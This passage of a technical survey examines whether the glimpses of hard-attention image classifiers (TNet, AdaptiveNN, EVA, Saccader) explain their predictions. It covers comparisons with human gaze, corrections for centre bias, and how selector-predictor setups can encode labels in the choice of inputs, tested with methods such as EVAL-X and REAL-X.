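TNet becomes less likely to choose the lawn, even though its answer was right. The same calculation would also make it less likely to choose a crop that helps only in combination with another, such as one showing a wing bar that separates two species once the beak has ruled out the rest. TNet's training therefore favours crops that are informative on their own.

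Without per-feature regularization, TNet's top-1 accuracy on ImageNet falls from 73.12% to 65.21% with one location, from 74.41% to 67.33% with three, and from 74.62% to 68.55% with five. This makes TNet less accurate than Saccader, which it otherwise outperforms.

This result can't prove that TNet learned to choose better regions, because the separate predictions also train the feature extractor, which has to recognise the same object from several crops at once. Papadopoulos and colleagues suspect that this prevents features from becoming useful only in combination. They introduced the method to improve the policy, then found that the extra training of the features helped too. The ablation removes both effects together.

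### Displaying a weight beside each region

For photographs of birds, Papadopoulos and colleagues replaced the plain average with a weighted one. An extra module takes the feature vectors of all the regions and outputs a weight for each, and the weights sum to one. The paper's illustrations show the top three crops with their weights, and the weight of the coarse view. Papadopoulos and colleagues consider these weights a significant help in interpreting the predictions.

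The weights add information that a list of crops lacks. For instance, they can show that most of the weight in a prediction went to the coarse view, which would be a reason not to rely on the crops as an explanation. But the weights are soft attention applied after hard attention, so a small weight does not mean a small influence.

Suppose the final layer is linear and the model is deciding between two species:

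| Region | Weight | Score for species A | Score for species B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 0.5 | 3 | 4 |
| Wing | 0.3 | 3 | 4 |
| Coarse view | 0.2 | 9 | 2 |
| Weighted total | | 4.2 | 3.6 |

The model chooses species A solely because of the coarse view, which has the smallest weight. Both crops favour species B. Multiplying each weight by its region's class scores would show this, but the display includes only the weights.

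The locations can also be uninformative. On ImageNet and the bird photographs, Papadopoulos and colleagues found that TNet's crops overlapped with regions that make intuitive sense. On the satellite images, nearly all the objects of interest lie in the centre, and TNet learned to crop the centre almost regardless of the image's content. They call this a correct heuristic that produces a biased policy, and conclude that a fully informative policy needs more varied training images. The satellite model's explanation would accurately show a user where the crops were and require no extra computation, but it would be nearly the same for every image.

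### AdaptiveNN and the decision to stop

In TNet, the user sets the number of crops, and every image gets the same number. Papadopoulos and colleagues wanted later versions to learn how many crops each image needs. AdaptiveNN, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, sets the number for each image. They call its coarse view a glance and its detailed crops fixations, after the pauses of the human eye.

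The ImageNet version built on DeiT-S, a small transformer, starts with an image of 288 by 288 pixels and proceeds as follows:

1. It shrinks the image to 112 by 112 pixels and runs the first eight blocks of a DeiT network on it. The result is a grid of features covering the whole scene, which Wang and colleagues call the internal representation.
2. A value network uses this representation to estimate how much further fixations would reduce the error. If the estimate is at or below a threshold, the model stops and goes to step 5.
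3. Otherwise, a policy network outputs the coordinates of the next fixation, and the model crops a square of 112 by 112 pixels there, about 15% of the image. During training, it draws the location from a bell curve around those coordinates, as RAM does. In use, it takes the coordinates exactly, so the same image always gives the same fixations.
4. A second, complete DeiT network processes the crop. The model adds the resulting features to the internal representation at the matching places, with each feature affecting only a window of five by five positions, and returns to step 2.
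5. Four final blocks turn the internal representation into class scores.

TNet's averaging gives each region a separate contribution to the class score. AdaptiveNN's final blocks combine features from across the scene, so a user can't divide its class score among the fixations in this way. The advantage is that AdaptiveNN's internal representation keeps the spatial arrangement of what the model has processed.

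The fixations also depend on one another. Before the second network processes a crop, it receives the features that the internal representation already holds for that part of the scene. Wang and colleagues compare this to the way human attention moves to a new spot just before the eyes do. The network does not have to start afresh with each crop, but the features of a fixation then depend on more than the pixels inside the crop.

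The value network provides the model's estimate for each image, and the thresholds depend on the user's limit on average computation. A search procedure finds the thresholds that give the best accuracy within that limit. Changing them requires no retraining.

### Splitting the training objective in two

AdaptiveNN has to learn both to extract features and to choose locations. Wang and colleagues prove that one objective, the lowest average classification loss over the model's possible fixations, is enough for both. For a single fixation l, drawn with probability p(l), the gradient of the average loss splits in two:

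∇ Σ p(l) · loss(l) = Σ p(l) · ∇ loss(l) + Σ p(l) · loss(l) · ∇ log p(l)

Wang and colleagues call the first sum representation learning, which trains the network to classify better from the fixations it gets. The second is reinforcement learning, which uses the loss to penalize the chosen location. They call it self-rewarding because the reward is the negative of the model's own loss, so training needs no labels for where to look. The theorem extends this to sequences of varying length. The same split produced the two terms in TNet's rule, with log p(y | l, x) in place of the loss.

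In practice, Wang and colleagues' method differs from RAM in its reward. They reward a fixation for how much it reduces the loss, not only for whether the final answer is right. They also give it credit for later reductions, discounted by a factor γ for each further step, with γ = 0.5 on ImageNet.

Suppose the loss is 1.0 after the first fixation, 0.6 after the second and third, and 0.2 after the fourth. With γ at 0.5, and ignoring a constant factor, the second fixation's discounted reward is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.5. The third fixation didn't change the loss, but its discounted reward is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 because the loss fell after the fourth. The fourth fixation's reward is 0.4. If γ were zero, the third fixation would get no reward, but neither would a fixation that only helped the model find a better place to look next.

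The value network learns to predict these totals. Its prediction is the baseline during training, and after training it determines when the model stops.

Two additions to the training loss help the networks learn. One trains the fixation network on shrunken copies of the whole image, because it learns slowly from crops alone. The other uses the prediction after the last fixation as a target for the earlier predictions, which improves accuracy when the model stops early.

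### What Wang and colleagues mean by interpretability

Wang and colleagues call the fixations "a critical window into interpreting the decision-making processes" of the model, but they do not formally define interpretability. Their evidence on ImageNet is that the fixations fall on parts that distinguish classes, such as the heads of animals and the knobs and nozzles of coffee machines. On more specialised collections, they fall on birds' beaks, car lights and aircraft engines. The number of fixations also makes sense to a viewer, since the model takes more of them when an object is small, distant or photographed from an unusual angle.

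Proponents of this view liken using a model's glimpses to explain its predictions to studying human vision by eye tracking. They also compare the glimpses with human gaze and with clinicians' markings on lung images. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, all of this is evidence of plausibility, not of faithfulness.

An experiment on how to choose fixations shows that they are not simply a cheaper form of heatmap. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on the features of the fixations only, without the glance, and compared AdaptiveNN's learned policy with other ways of choosing locations. One alternative computed a GradCAM heatmap from the glance and placed fixations where it was brightest. Another fitted a set of bell curves to the heatmap and used their centres. These are the top-1 accuracies on ImageNet with DeiT-S:

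| How the locations were chosen | One fixation (%) | Four fixations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 78.2 | 81.8 |
| GradCAM with fitted bell curves | 77.0 | 80.9 |
| GradCAM | 76.7 | 80.4 |
| Centre first, then corners | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| Random | 73.5 | 79.4 |

GradCAM did barely better than a fixed rule that ignores the image's content. This is likely because the heatmap marks what supported the model's first prediction, whereas the policy learns where a closer view would improve that prediction. If so, a fixation shows where a closer view was likely to help, rather than what the answer was based on. The gap between the learned policy and random choice shrinks from 4.7 points with one fixation to 2.4 with four.

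The evidence is stronger for the decision to stop than for the locations. The average loss on test images was 0.26 when the value network's first estimate was close to zero and 1.58 when it was 0.75. Reversing the rule, so that the model stopped early on images with high estimates, made the model less efficient. A user can therefore treat a long series of fixations as a sign that the image was difficult for the model.

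### When saving computation leaves nothing to show

Stopping early saves computation but also shortens the explanation. AdaptiveNN can stop after the glance, which leaves no fixations to display. The only explanation for the prediction is then that a blurred view of the whole picture was enough. At the smallest computational budget that Wang and colleagues report for DeiT-S on ImageNet, AdaptiveNN stops after the glance for 91.2% of images. The share falls to 14.3% at roughly the budget where AdaptiveNN matches the ordinary network's best accuracy, and to 2.8% at the largest budget.

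The same problem arises when TNet varies its number of crops. In *Exploring Budgeted Image Classification with Content-Sensitive Resource Allocation*, Papadopoulos (2026) gave the trained satellite model a budget for a whole batch of images. His method first calculates how many images can have no crops, one crop, two crops and so on. It then classifies every image from the coarse view, keeps the most confident predictions, and inspects the remaining images more closely.

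With this method, the number of crops an image gets depends on the other images in its batch. The same photograph could get no crops in a batch of hard images, where its prediction ranks among the most confident, and several in a batch of easy ones. AdaptiveNN avoids this by comparing each image with a fixed threshold. But Papadopoulos points out that with a fixed threshold, a new batch may exceed the budget.

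Glimpses are most likely to both explain a prediction and save computation when the image is large and the evidence in it is small. Wang and colleagues tested AdaptiveNN on recognising speed-limit signs in road scenes of 960 by 1,280 pixels. The glance reduced the whole image to 192 by 192 pixels, so a sign 40 pixels across would shrink to about 6 by 8, too small to read. In another test, the model had to find particular digits among six to ten scattered over a black background. The glance gave so little information about individual digits that Wang and colleagues left its features out of the prediction and used only the fixations. AdaptiveNN found a single requested digit in 95.2% of images and all five of a requested set in 87.0%, though training penalised fixating on empty background.

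## The view that human-like glimpses make a classifier easier to understand

Some researchers want a model's glimpses to follow a path that a person might have taken, as well as show which regions the model processed. Pan and colleagues, who built EVA with this aim, call a scanpath an "auditable record of what evidence was requested to support a decision". On this view, the record is more useful the more it resembles human looking, because users can relate it to how they would have examined the picture themselves.

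EVA records the order of its glimpses and makes a prediction after each one, so a user can see when the prediction changed. In one of Pan and colleagues' examples, EVA classified an aeroplane as a ship while its glimpses showed mostly background, then switched to the correct class once they reached the fuselage and wings. In another, it settled on "truck" for a car after its glimpses had shown enough to identify a road vehicle but not enough to tell which kind. A heatmap has no order, so it could not show either sequence.

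However, a scanpath records only one run. EVA still draws its glimpse locations at random after training, and it classified one photograph as "airplane" on one run and "dog" on another.

### How EVA chooses its glimpses

Pan and colleagues tested EVA mainly on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. EVA takes 12 glimpses of each image, each combining a sharp 8 by 8 pixel crop (the fovea) with a coarser view of the surrounding 16 by 16 pixels (the periphery). If the sharp crops did not overlap, they would cover three quarters of the image, so EVA is less selective here than the word "glimpse" suggests.

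EVA extends MRAM, an earlier model from the same group with a two-level memory. The lower level chooses the next location and the upper level classifies the image. EVA adds three components:

- A small convolutional network processes the fovea, while a simpler encoder handles the periphery.
- Variance control changes how widely the model looks around. EVA keeps two running averages of its prediction error, one fast and one slow. When they diverge, it widens the bell curve from which it draws locations, which in RAM has a fixed width. During training, the error comes from the correct label. In use there is no label, so EVA relies on how much its own prediction changes between glimpses.
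- A gate controls how far each new glimpse can alter the upper level of the memory.

EVA learns from class labels alone, without human gaze data, so any resemblance between its glimpses and human gaze must come from its design and the task.

### Correcting for the pull of the centre

For comparison, Pan and colleagues used Gaze-CIFAR-10, which records people's eye movements as they identify CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 1,024 pixels across. They grouped the hundreds of gaze points in each recording into fixations and kept 12, to match EVA's 12 glimpses.

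Four standard measures then compare the model with the person. Dynamic time warping (DTW) lines up the two sequences as well as possible and measures the remaining distance between them, so lower is better. ScanMatch scores how well the two sequences agree in place and order. The other two, NSS and AUC, ignore order and measure how well the model's locations match the places where people looked most.

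All four can give a model a high score for the wrong reason, because people tend to look at the centre of a picture. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports this tendency in people when they viewed pictures freely and, less strongly, when they searched for an object. The AI models it tested showed the tendency only in free viewing. Photographers also tend to put their subject in the middle, so a model can score well by hardly moving its glimpses from the centre.

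Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Debiasing Central Fixation Confounds Reveals a Peripheral "Sweet Spot" for Human-like Scanpaths*, measured how well a policy would do if it looked at the exact centre 12 times. They then designed a corrected score, the Gaze Consistency Score, which takes four steps:

1. Rescale each measure so that 0 is the result of staring at one corner and 1 is the result of comparing a human scanpath with itself.
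2. Subtract the rescaled result of the always-centre policy.
3. Average the four differences.
4. Add up to 0.1 for human-like movement, judged by six statistics such as total path length and how much of the image the scanpath covers.

The table applies the first two steps to EVA's results, with the reference values from the centre-bias paper.

| Measure | Always corner | Always centre | EVA | EVA minus centre, rescaled |
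|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTW (lower is better) | 2,023.87 | 702.24 | 856.29 | −0.076 |
| ScanMatch | 0.013 | 0.300 | 0.316 | +0.016 |
| NSS | −0.053 | 1.145 | 0.481 | −0.109 |
| AUC | 0.541 | 0.652 | 0.692 | +0.089 |

The always-centre policy beats EVA on two of the four measures, and the last column averages −0.020. EVA's published score is 0.064, so the bonus for movement must add about 0.084. The bonus compares averages over the whole set of images, so a model that moves roughly as much as people do can get it even if it looks at different things. By the same arithmetic, EVA-Mobile, a version with a larger pretrained network (MobileNetV3), beats the always-centre policy by only 0.003 before the bonus.

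All these scores are small. An exact copy of the human scanpath would score about 0.75, though no second person would match the first exactly either. The centre-bias paper shows the gap more directly. The glimpses of its most human-like model, a version of MRAM, moved a total of 190.5 pixels per image, while people's gaze moved 429.9. Pan and colleagues therefore claim only that this model is more human-like than the others.

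### Whether accuracy costs human-likeness

Pan and colleagues argue that hard-attention models are subject to an "alignment tax", meaning that as their features become stronger and their accuracy rises, they depend less on choosing informative glimpses and their scanpaths become less human-like. EVA's variance control and gate are meant to reduce this tax. Pan and colleagues tested this idea by removing components from EVA one or two at a time.

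| Model | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Centre-corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| EVA | 79.77 | 0.064 |
| EVA-Mobile | 76.14 | 0.080 |
| Saccader | 77.80 | −0.001 |
| MRAM with periphery | 58.24 | 0.057 |
| EVA, convolutional network only | 69.99 | −0.023 |
| EVA without convolutional network | 62.41 | 0.057 |
| EVA without gate | 78.96 | 0.026 |
| EVA, gate only | 55.61 | 0.051 |
| EVA without variance control | 75.14 | 0.032 |
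| EVA, variance control only | 63.36 | 0.053 |
| EVA, trained without label-based error | 73.78 | 0.065 |

The best evidence for a trade-off between accuracy and the corrected score comes from adding only a convolutional network to MRAM, which raises accuracy by almost 12 points and lowers the corrected score from 0.057 to −0.023. Saccader also combines high accuracy with a low score, but it is a weaker example because Pan and colleagues replaced its BagNet with an ordinary ResNet and ordered its patches by their scores to make something resembling a scanpath.

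The rest of the table fits the claim poorly. Adding variance control and the gate to the network-only version raises accuracy by another ten points and the corrected score to 0.064. The full EVA beats six of its seven reduced versions on both accuracy and human-likeness, and the seventh scores only 0.001 higher on human-likeness. Across all nine versions of EVA, the correlation between accuracy and the corrected score is practically zero.

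However, the correction may hide some of the human-likeness that EVA loses with its convolutional network. Without the network, EVA is closer to people than the full model on all four original measures, and its corrected score is lower only because it gets a smaller bonus for movement. The network seems to draw EVA away from the places where people look, even though the full model moves around in a more human way.

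EVA-Mobile loses 3.6 points of accuracy and gains 0.016 in the corrected score, which Pan and colleagues present as the same trade-off. But EVA-Mobile uses the stronger, pretrained network, and if the tax holds, stronger features should have made its glimpses less human-like.

Adding a periphery to a model produces a more consistent trade-off between accuracy and human-likeness. Pan and colleagues tested RAM, DRAM and MRAM with and without one. The periphery lowered accuracy in all three, by 0.7, 2.6 and 5.9 points, and raised the corrected human-likeness score each time. Similarly, the most accurate model in the centre-bias paper had no periphery, with 65.31% accuracy and a human-likeness score of 0.006, while the most human-like model had one, with 58.50% and 0.029. Yet accuracy and human-likeness were modestly correlated across all the models in that paper, which Pan and colleagues took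 as a sign that learning to classify encourages some human-like looking.

Some design choices therefore make glimpses more human-like but reduce accuracy, though these results do not show that improving accuracy generally makes glimpses less human-like. The EVA experiments also used a single random seed, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

### A test on people searching for objects

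COCO-Search18 records people's eye movements as they look for a named object in a photograph of an everyday scene. Pan and colleagues trained EVA-Mobile to classify photographs from the related COCO collection, using only labels, and then compared its scanpaths with the searchers' without training it further. EVA-Mobile had no target to search for, so the comparison tests whether a policy learned for one task resembles human behaviour in another.

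EVA-Mobile matched the human searchers' gaze more closely than the other hard-attention models on three of the four measures; Saccader did better on the fourth, NSS. EVA-Mobile's DTW distance was 280, compared with 333 for Saccader and 500 for RAM. Gazeformer, a model trained to predict human gaze, had a much lower distance of 168.

Most of EVA-Mobile's lead came from pretraining on ImageNet. Without it, the distance rose to 513, slightly worse than RAM's, and accuracy on COCO fell from 55.82% to 45.81%. In this case, the stronger features from pretraining made the model both more accurate and more human-like, which is the opposite of an alignment tax.

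These results include no correction for people's tendency to look towards the centre, and no comparison with a policy that always looks there. The tendency is weaker when people are searching, but it remains, so part of the resemblance may again come from where things appear in the photographs.

### AdaptiveNN beside human observers

Wang and colleagues compared AdaptiveNN with people in three ways. The first comparison used SALICON, a set of photographs with maps of where about 60 online participants directed their attention during five seconds of free viewing. AdaptiveNN, trained only on ImageNet, chose three regions in each photograph. Wang and colleagues measured how much of the participants' attention fell inside those regions, on a scale where random regions score 0 and regions chosen from one participant's attention score 1 on average.

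AdaptiveNN scored 1.09 on one half of the collection and 1.11 on the other. GradCAM scored −0.09 on both halves, and 0.44 and 0.48 when a further step picked out the centres of its bright areas. A model can score above 1 without being more human-like than a person, because each participant attends to some places that few others do. A model that picks only popular places can therefore match the group better than a typical participant does.

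A rule of three looks, one at the centre and then two at corners, scored only 0.08 and 0.13. Centre bias is therefore a less likely explanation here than it is for EVA, although a rule that looks mostly at corners is easy to beat.

For the second comparison, ten volunteers rated how hard it was to classify images from six ImageNet categories. Their average ratings correlated with the first estimate of AdaptiveNN's value network, which is used to determine whether the model takes another fixation. The correlation ranged from 0.54 for snowploughs to 0.81 for monarch butterflies. Correlations for individual volunteers varied much more, from 0.12 to 0.87. A long series of fixations may therefore be a sign that a person would also have found the image hard.

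The third comparison was a "visual Turing test". In each trial, 39 judges saw two groups of three images, marked with regions that a person or a machine had supposedly looked at, and had to pick the machine's group. When one group came from AdaptiveNN, they were right 51.2% of the time, about the same as guessing. In control trials, they were right 49.3% of the time when both groups came from people and 79.8% when one was random. A parallel test with difficulty ratings gave 49.9%, 49.1% and 82.3% in the same three conditions.

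The test of locations was easier to pass than it sounds. Wang and colleagues drew the "human" regions from the pooled map of all the participants, not from any one person's scanpath. The pooled map has no viewing order, so the test cannot show that AdaptiveNN looks at things in a human sequence. The only machine-like alternative was random placement, and judges might have been equally unable to recognise a cruder policy that favoured faces and large objects.

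### Finding lung lesions from labels alone

In medicine, researchers can compare a model's glimpses with the location of the disease, which matters more to a doctor than where people tend to look. Wang and colleagues trained AdaptiveNN to detect pneumonia using about 30,000 chest X-rays, with 15% held out for testing. The training labels recorded only whether each patient had pneumonia. Eighteen radiologists from 16 institutions had also drawn boxes around the cloudy areas of lung that indicate the disease, but the model never received these boxes.

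AdaptiveNN detected pneumonia significantly better than an ordinary network, and Wang and colleagues report that its fixations aligned closely with the radiologists' boxes. They support the claim about alignment with example X-rays that show both the fixations and the radiologists' boxes. These examples show that a model can learn to find lesions without anyone marking them, but not how often it does so or how often it fixates on healthy tissue instead.

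A match of this kind is more useful than a resemblance to free viewing because it helps a radiologist check the model's result. If the model predicts pneumonia and its fixations fall on a cloudy area, the radiologist can examine the same area. If the fixations fall on a shoulder instead, the radiologist has reason to doubt the result.

### What resemblance can and cannot establish

Comparing a model's glimpses with human gaze shows whether the model and people looked in the same places, but does not involve the model's prediction. Resemblance is therefore evidence that the glimpses are a plausible explanation of the prediction, but not that they are a faithful one.

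A scanpath can look human without explaining a classifier's decision. Gazeformer predicts human gaze and does not classify anything, yet its corrected human-likeness score on CIFAR-10 was 0.068, slightly higher than EVA's. If someone displayed its scanpath beside the output of an unrelated classifier, the scanpath would look as human as EVA's but would not explain that output. Conversely, GradCAM's heatmaps depend on what a network has learned, as Adebayo and colleagues found, but in Wang and colleagues' test its locations were no more human-like than random ones.

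EVA classifies an image from the crops it takes, so its scanpath is connected to its prediction, but that connection would be just as strong if EVA took crops where no person would look.

Defenders of human-like glimpses can argue that the resemblance helps people check a classifier's predictions. Someone who reviews many predictions has expectations about where the evidence for a bird or a tumour should be. They can quickly check a scanpath that meets those expectations, and one that departs from them may be a sign that the classifier is using a shortcut, such as recognising a ship by the water around it.

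A scanpath can warn of a shortcut only if the shortcut makes it look odd. Hands and faces attract both people's attention and AdaptiveNN's fixations, so a model that recognised a tench by the angler's fingers, as BagNet did, could produce a human-looking scanpath. An odd scanpath can also be a false alarm, since the most accurate model in the centre-bias paper was not the most human-like. If designers favour models with human-looking scanpaths, odd scanpaths will become rarer even if shortcuts remain just as common.

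Neither group has tested whether human-like scanpaths help people catch errors. Wang and colleagues asked judges to identify the machine, but not to find its mistakes. Pan and colleagues suggest a related test for future work, replacing some of EVA's fixations with human ones while keeping the rest of the model the same. If accuracy rose, that would suggest that EVA's fixations had been in the wrong places. If it did not, the fault would more likely lie in how EVA processed the evidence, which a scanpath does not show.

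## The view that the choice of glimpses can hide how the decision was made

Elsayed and colleagues concede that Saccader's selector uses the entire image and that its choices remain difficult to interpret. Sceptics argue from this that a user who sees six patches knows what evidence the predictor had, but not why the selector picked those six out of 361 candidates or what elsewhere in the image led to that choice.

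The selector may learn to recognise the class itself, because it is trained on the same labels as the predictor and often has access to more of the image. Its choice of patches could then encode the class, and what those patches show might have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

### How a selector can pass on the answer

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, worked out how this happens. They studied L2X and INVASE, two explanation methods with the same two parts as a glimpse model. A selector picks some of the inputs, which may be pixels, words or laboratory values, and a predictor classifies from a copy with all the other inputs blanked out. Training adjusts both parts together to maximise the average of

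log p(y | selected inputs) − λ · R(s)

Here y is the correct label and s is the selection, a list with a 1 for each selected input and a 0 for each blanked one. R(s) is a penalty that grows with the number of selected inputs, and λ sets its weight. INVASE uses this form, while L2X drops the penalty and fixes the number of selected inputs in advance. Glimpse models such as RAM closely resemble L2X because they also take a fixed number of glimpses and learn from whether the answer was right.

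The objective rewards accurate predictions from few inputs, regardless of how the predictor achieves that accuracy. The predictor receives the selected values, but it can also detect which inputs are blank, so the pattern of blanks can serve as a code.

Jethani and colleagues prove that if the inputs fully determine the label and there are at least as many inputs as classes, the best solution to the INVASE objective never selects more than one input. The proof relies on counting the signals a selector can send by picking one input or none. For a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit, there are 785 such signals, and the selector needs only ten. It can recognise the digit from the full image, then pick one pixel for a 0, another for a 1, and so on. The predictor only has to learn which pixel stands for which digit. This gives perfect accuracy, and any further pixel would add to the penalty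 without improving the prediction.

A second proof covers cases where the inputs do not fully determine the label. The selection can then encode the selector's uncertainty, because different selections can stand for different sets of class probabilities, such as 70% husky and 30% wolf.

L2X learned a code of this kind in practice. When Jethani and colleagues allowed it one pixel per image, it classified 96.0% of test digits correctly, compared with 97.8% for a network that received every pixel. No single pixel can identify a handwritten digit that well. BASE-X, a version they built for comparison, encoded some 1s and 7s by selecting a few pixels or none.

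Language researchers had noticed the danger a little earlier. In *The Explanation Game*, Treviso and Martins (2020) trained one model to pick words from a text and another to predict a classifier's decision from those words. They worried that the two models would learn a "trivial" protocol, so they barred the first from selecting very common words, which carry little meaning and could easily serve as a code. They also call hard attention "arguably more faithful" than soft attention.

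### Evidence that steers the choice but never appears

A selector can also mislead without encoding the label directly. Some inputs matter only because they determine which other inputs matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a patient with chest pain will die. Troponin in the blood indicates injury to the heart. If its level is abnormal, a scan of the heart is the most informative test, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can check the troponin level and then display only the scan or only the X-ray. The predictor can infer the level from which test it received, so displaying troponin as well would increase the penalty without improving the prediction. Jethani and colleagues prove that the best solution to the joint objective always omits inputs that matter only in this way.

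Jethani and colleagues tested this on three artificial datasets with 11 inputs each. One input determined which of the others set the label, so a correct explanation would always include it. L2X included it in 24.3% to 61.5% of cases, depending on the dataset, and INVASE in 37.6% to 47.2%. The proof predicts a rate of zero, and the researchers attribute the difference to imperfect training in INVASE and to L2X having room to select unnecessary inputs.

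In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) built a version with pictures. Each image has two rows, each with a colour patch on the left and a photograph of a cat or dog on the right. The label is the upper animal if the upper colour patch is blue, and the lower animal if it is red. An explanation that shows only the relevant animal looks convincing, but it omits the colour that made that animal relevant.

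Suppose both colours and both animals are equally common, and someone sees only a dog in the upper right. The label is certainly "dog" if the colour was blue, and it is "dog" half the time if the colour was red, so the dog alone makes the label 75% likely. If that person also knows that the selector always displays the relevant animal, the probability rises to 100%. Puli and colleagues define encoding by this gap. A selection encodes if

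p(y | content, selected) ≠ p(y | content)

where "content" means the values in the selected region and "selected" means the fact that the selector chose that region for this image. If the two sides are equal, all the information about the label lies in what the user can see.

### How much a few locations can carry

The same arithmetic applies to glimpses. Saccader chooses among 361 locations, so one choice can carry up to log₂ 361, or about 8.5 bits. Naming one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. One location therefore cannot identify every class, but two can, because they form 361 × 360 / 2 = 64,980 unordered pairs, about 65 for each class.

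The surplus would make a code hard to spot. If 65 different pairs all stood for "husky", the selector could choose a pair that lay on the dog, and the glimpses would look sensible. Using six glimpses in order raises the capacity to about 51 bits, which is more than enough to encode class probabilities as well.

These figures are upper limits. For instance, RAM's random sampling blurs any code that depends on exact positions. A code based on location also works only if the predictor receives the location.

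### Which models could use a code

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) prove in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* that a selection carries no hidden information if and only if its probability depends only on the values of the selected inputs. If changing an unselected pixel could change the selection, the selection may reveal something about that pixel.

It therefore matters whether a model's predictor receives the glimpse locations and whether its selector uses pixels that the predictor never gets.

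| Model | Predictor receives the locations | Selector uses pixels withheld from the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| RAM | Yes | No |
| DRAM | Yes | Yes, the coarse view |
| TNet | Yes | No |
| Saccader | No | Yes, the rest of the image |

RAM's predictor receives the coordinates of each glimpse, which could in principle carry a code. But the first glimpse is random, and the selector chooses later ones using only the memory it shares with the predictor, so the coordinates can't give the predictor any information about the image that it doesn't already have. RAM therefore meets the condition of Oosterhuis and colleagues, although its designers had a different purpose. EVA follows the same scheme and also meets the condition.

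TNet's predictor also receives the locations, but its selector chooses them using only the coarse view and larger crops, which the predictor receives too. An explanation that includes the coarse view along with the crops therefore shows all the image content the selector used. If a display shows only the crops, their positions may reflect something in the coarse view that the user cannot see.

DRAM is more exposed to this problem. The coarse view determines where its first glimpse falls but never reaches the classifier. The classifier does receive the coordinates of that glimpse, so they could encode information from the coarse view. Withholding the coarse view was meant to make the glimpses matter more, but it also creates the conditions for such a code.

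The iFAM model has a similar weakness. Its selector processes the whole image, and its predictor is a transformer, which normally receives each token's position along with its content. The outline of the selected region could therefore carry information about the background that the mask removes.

### Patches that confirm an answer

Saccader's predictor receives only the content of the patches, not their coordinates. Elsayed and colleagues also built it without padding, the border of zeros that many convolutional networks add around an image. Padding can reveal how close a patch is to the edge. These two design choices rule out the simple code that L2X used for digits.

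The selector could still pick patches that support an answer it has, in effect, already reached from other evidence. Suppose an animal stands in snow, and 240 of the 361 patches score slightly higher for "husky" while the other 121 score slightly higher for "wolf". The average over all patches favours "husky". But if the selector has learned to associate snow with wolves, it can choose six patches of fur and ears from the 121, and the model will answer "wolf". The predictor did base its answer on the six displayed patches, and all six support it, but none of them shows the snow that led the selector to choose them.

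Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, tested a strategy like this on film reviews. They had a classifier read each full review and predict whether it was positive or negative, then displayed the ten words in the review most typical of the predicted label, without checking whether the classifier had relied on them. A separate model that received only those words recovered the correct label 83.7% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the original classifier. With 100 words, the separate model reached 92.4%. The displayed words can therefore predict the label well without showing how the classifier arrived at it.

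*Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that, in the extreme case where the method that picks the inputs knows the correct label, a few inputs can seem to predict the label better than all the inputs together. Saccader's selector does not receive the label when the model is in use, so it can steer the prediction only by using what it can recognise in the image.

Joint training could also change which class the predictor associates with a patch's content. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) describes this problem in beer reviews. If the selector happens to include a full stop only when a review is positive, the predictor can learn to treat full stops as a sign of praise, even though nothing in the reviews themselves links the two. Saccader's staged training gives it some protection because the predictor first learns from all the patches, but in the last stage it learns only from those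 the selector picks.

Saccader's accuracy suggests that its selector does not do much of the classifying. If the selector often led the predictor to the right class when the average of all patches gave a wrong one, Saccader would be more accurate than that average. It was about two points less accurate. This is only indirect evidence, since the selector's influence could correct some images while using fewer patches causes errors on others.

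### Whether training finds these solutions

The proofs of Jethani and colleagues describe the best possible solution to an objective, but training may not reach it. Baumhauer, Slijepcevic and Zeppelzauer applied L2X to photographs of cats and dogs in *Bounded logit attention* (2022), selecting eight of 49 squares in each image. There are about 450 million possible selections, and a code for two classes needs only two of them. L2X reached 96% accuracy with the soft weights used in training, but only 50%, no better than guessing, with a hard selection. It had learned neither a code nor a useful choice of squares. However, Baumhauer and colleagues had frozen most of the network, which left the predictor little freedom to learn a code.

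A result from their own model hints at the opposite. The model selects from a grid of features that a convolutional network computes, and its selector normally scores each feature with only weak information about the others. When they gave the selector a summary of the whole image, it chose a single feature with near certainty. They suspected that the summary let the selector "cheat", and they dropped the idea. But the features in such a network have large receptive fields, so one feature may have contained enough information to classify the image.

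The clearest case of a learned code is therefore still L2X on handwritten digits, where the images are small, the classes are few and the selector can pick any pixel. A glimpse usually contains some real evidence because it shows a whole patch, so a glimpse model needs a code less than a method restricted to one pixel does.

### Checking a selection with random subsets

Jethani and colleagues' test for codes, EVAL-X, uses a second classifier trained without the selector. During training, each value in the input has an even chance of being blanked out, so the pattern of blanks carries no information about the label and the classifier has to learn from the visible values. If it does much worse than the original predictor on the same selections, the original was probably relying on a code. Retraining a network on the selector's masked images would not expose the problem, because the new network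 could learn the code too.

REAL-X, their remedy, uses the same idea in training. The predictor learns only from random subsets, and the selector learns to find small subsets from which that predictor gives the right answer. Since the predictor never adapts to the selector, the two cannot agree on an arbitrary code. BASE-X has the same training machinery as REAL-X but adapts its predictor to the selector, so comparing the two isolates the effect of separate training. These are the results on handwritten digits:

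| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor (%) | Accuracy under EVAL-X (%) |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

L2X's accuracy falls almost to the 10% expected from guessing. REAL-X loses only seven points, and most of the pixels it selects lie along the strokes of the digit. On the three artificial datasets, REAL-X includes the steering input every time. It also selects more irrelevant inputs, which make up 10.7% of its selections on the first dataset, compared with 1.3% for INVASE.

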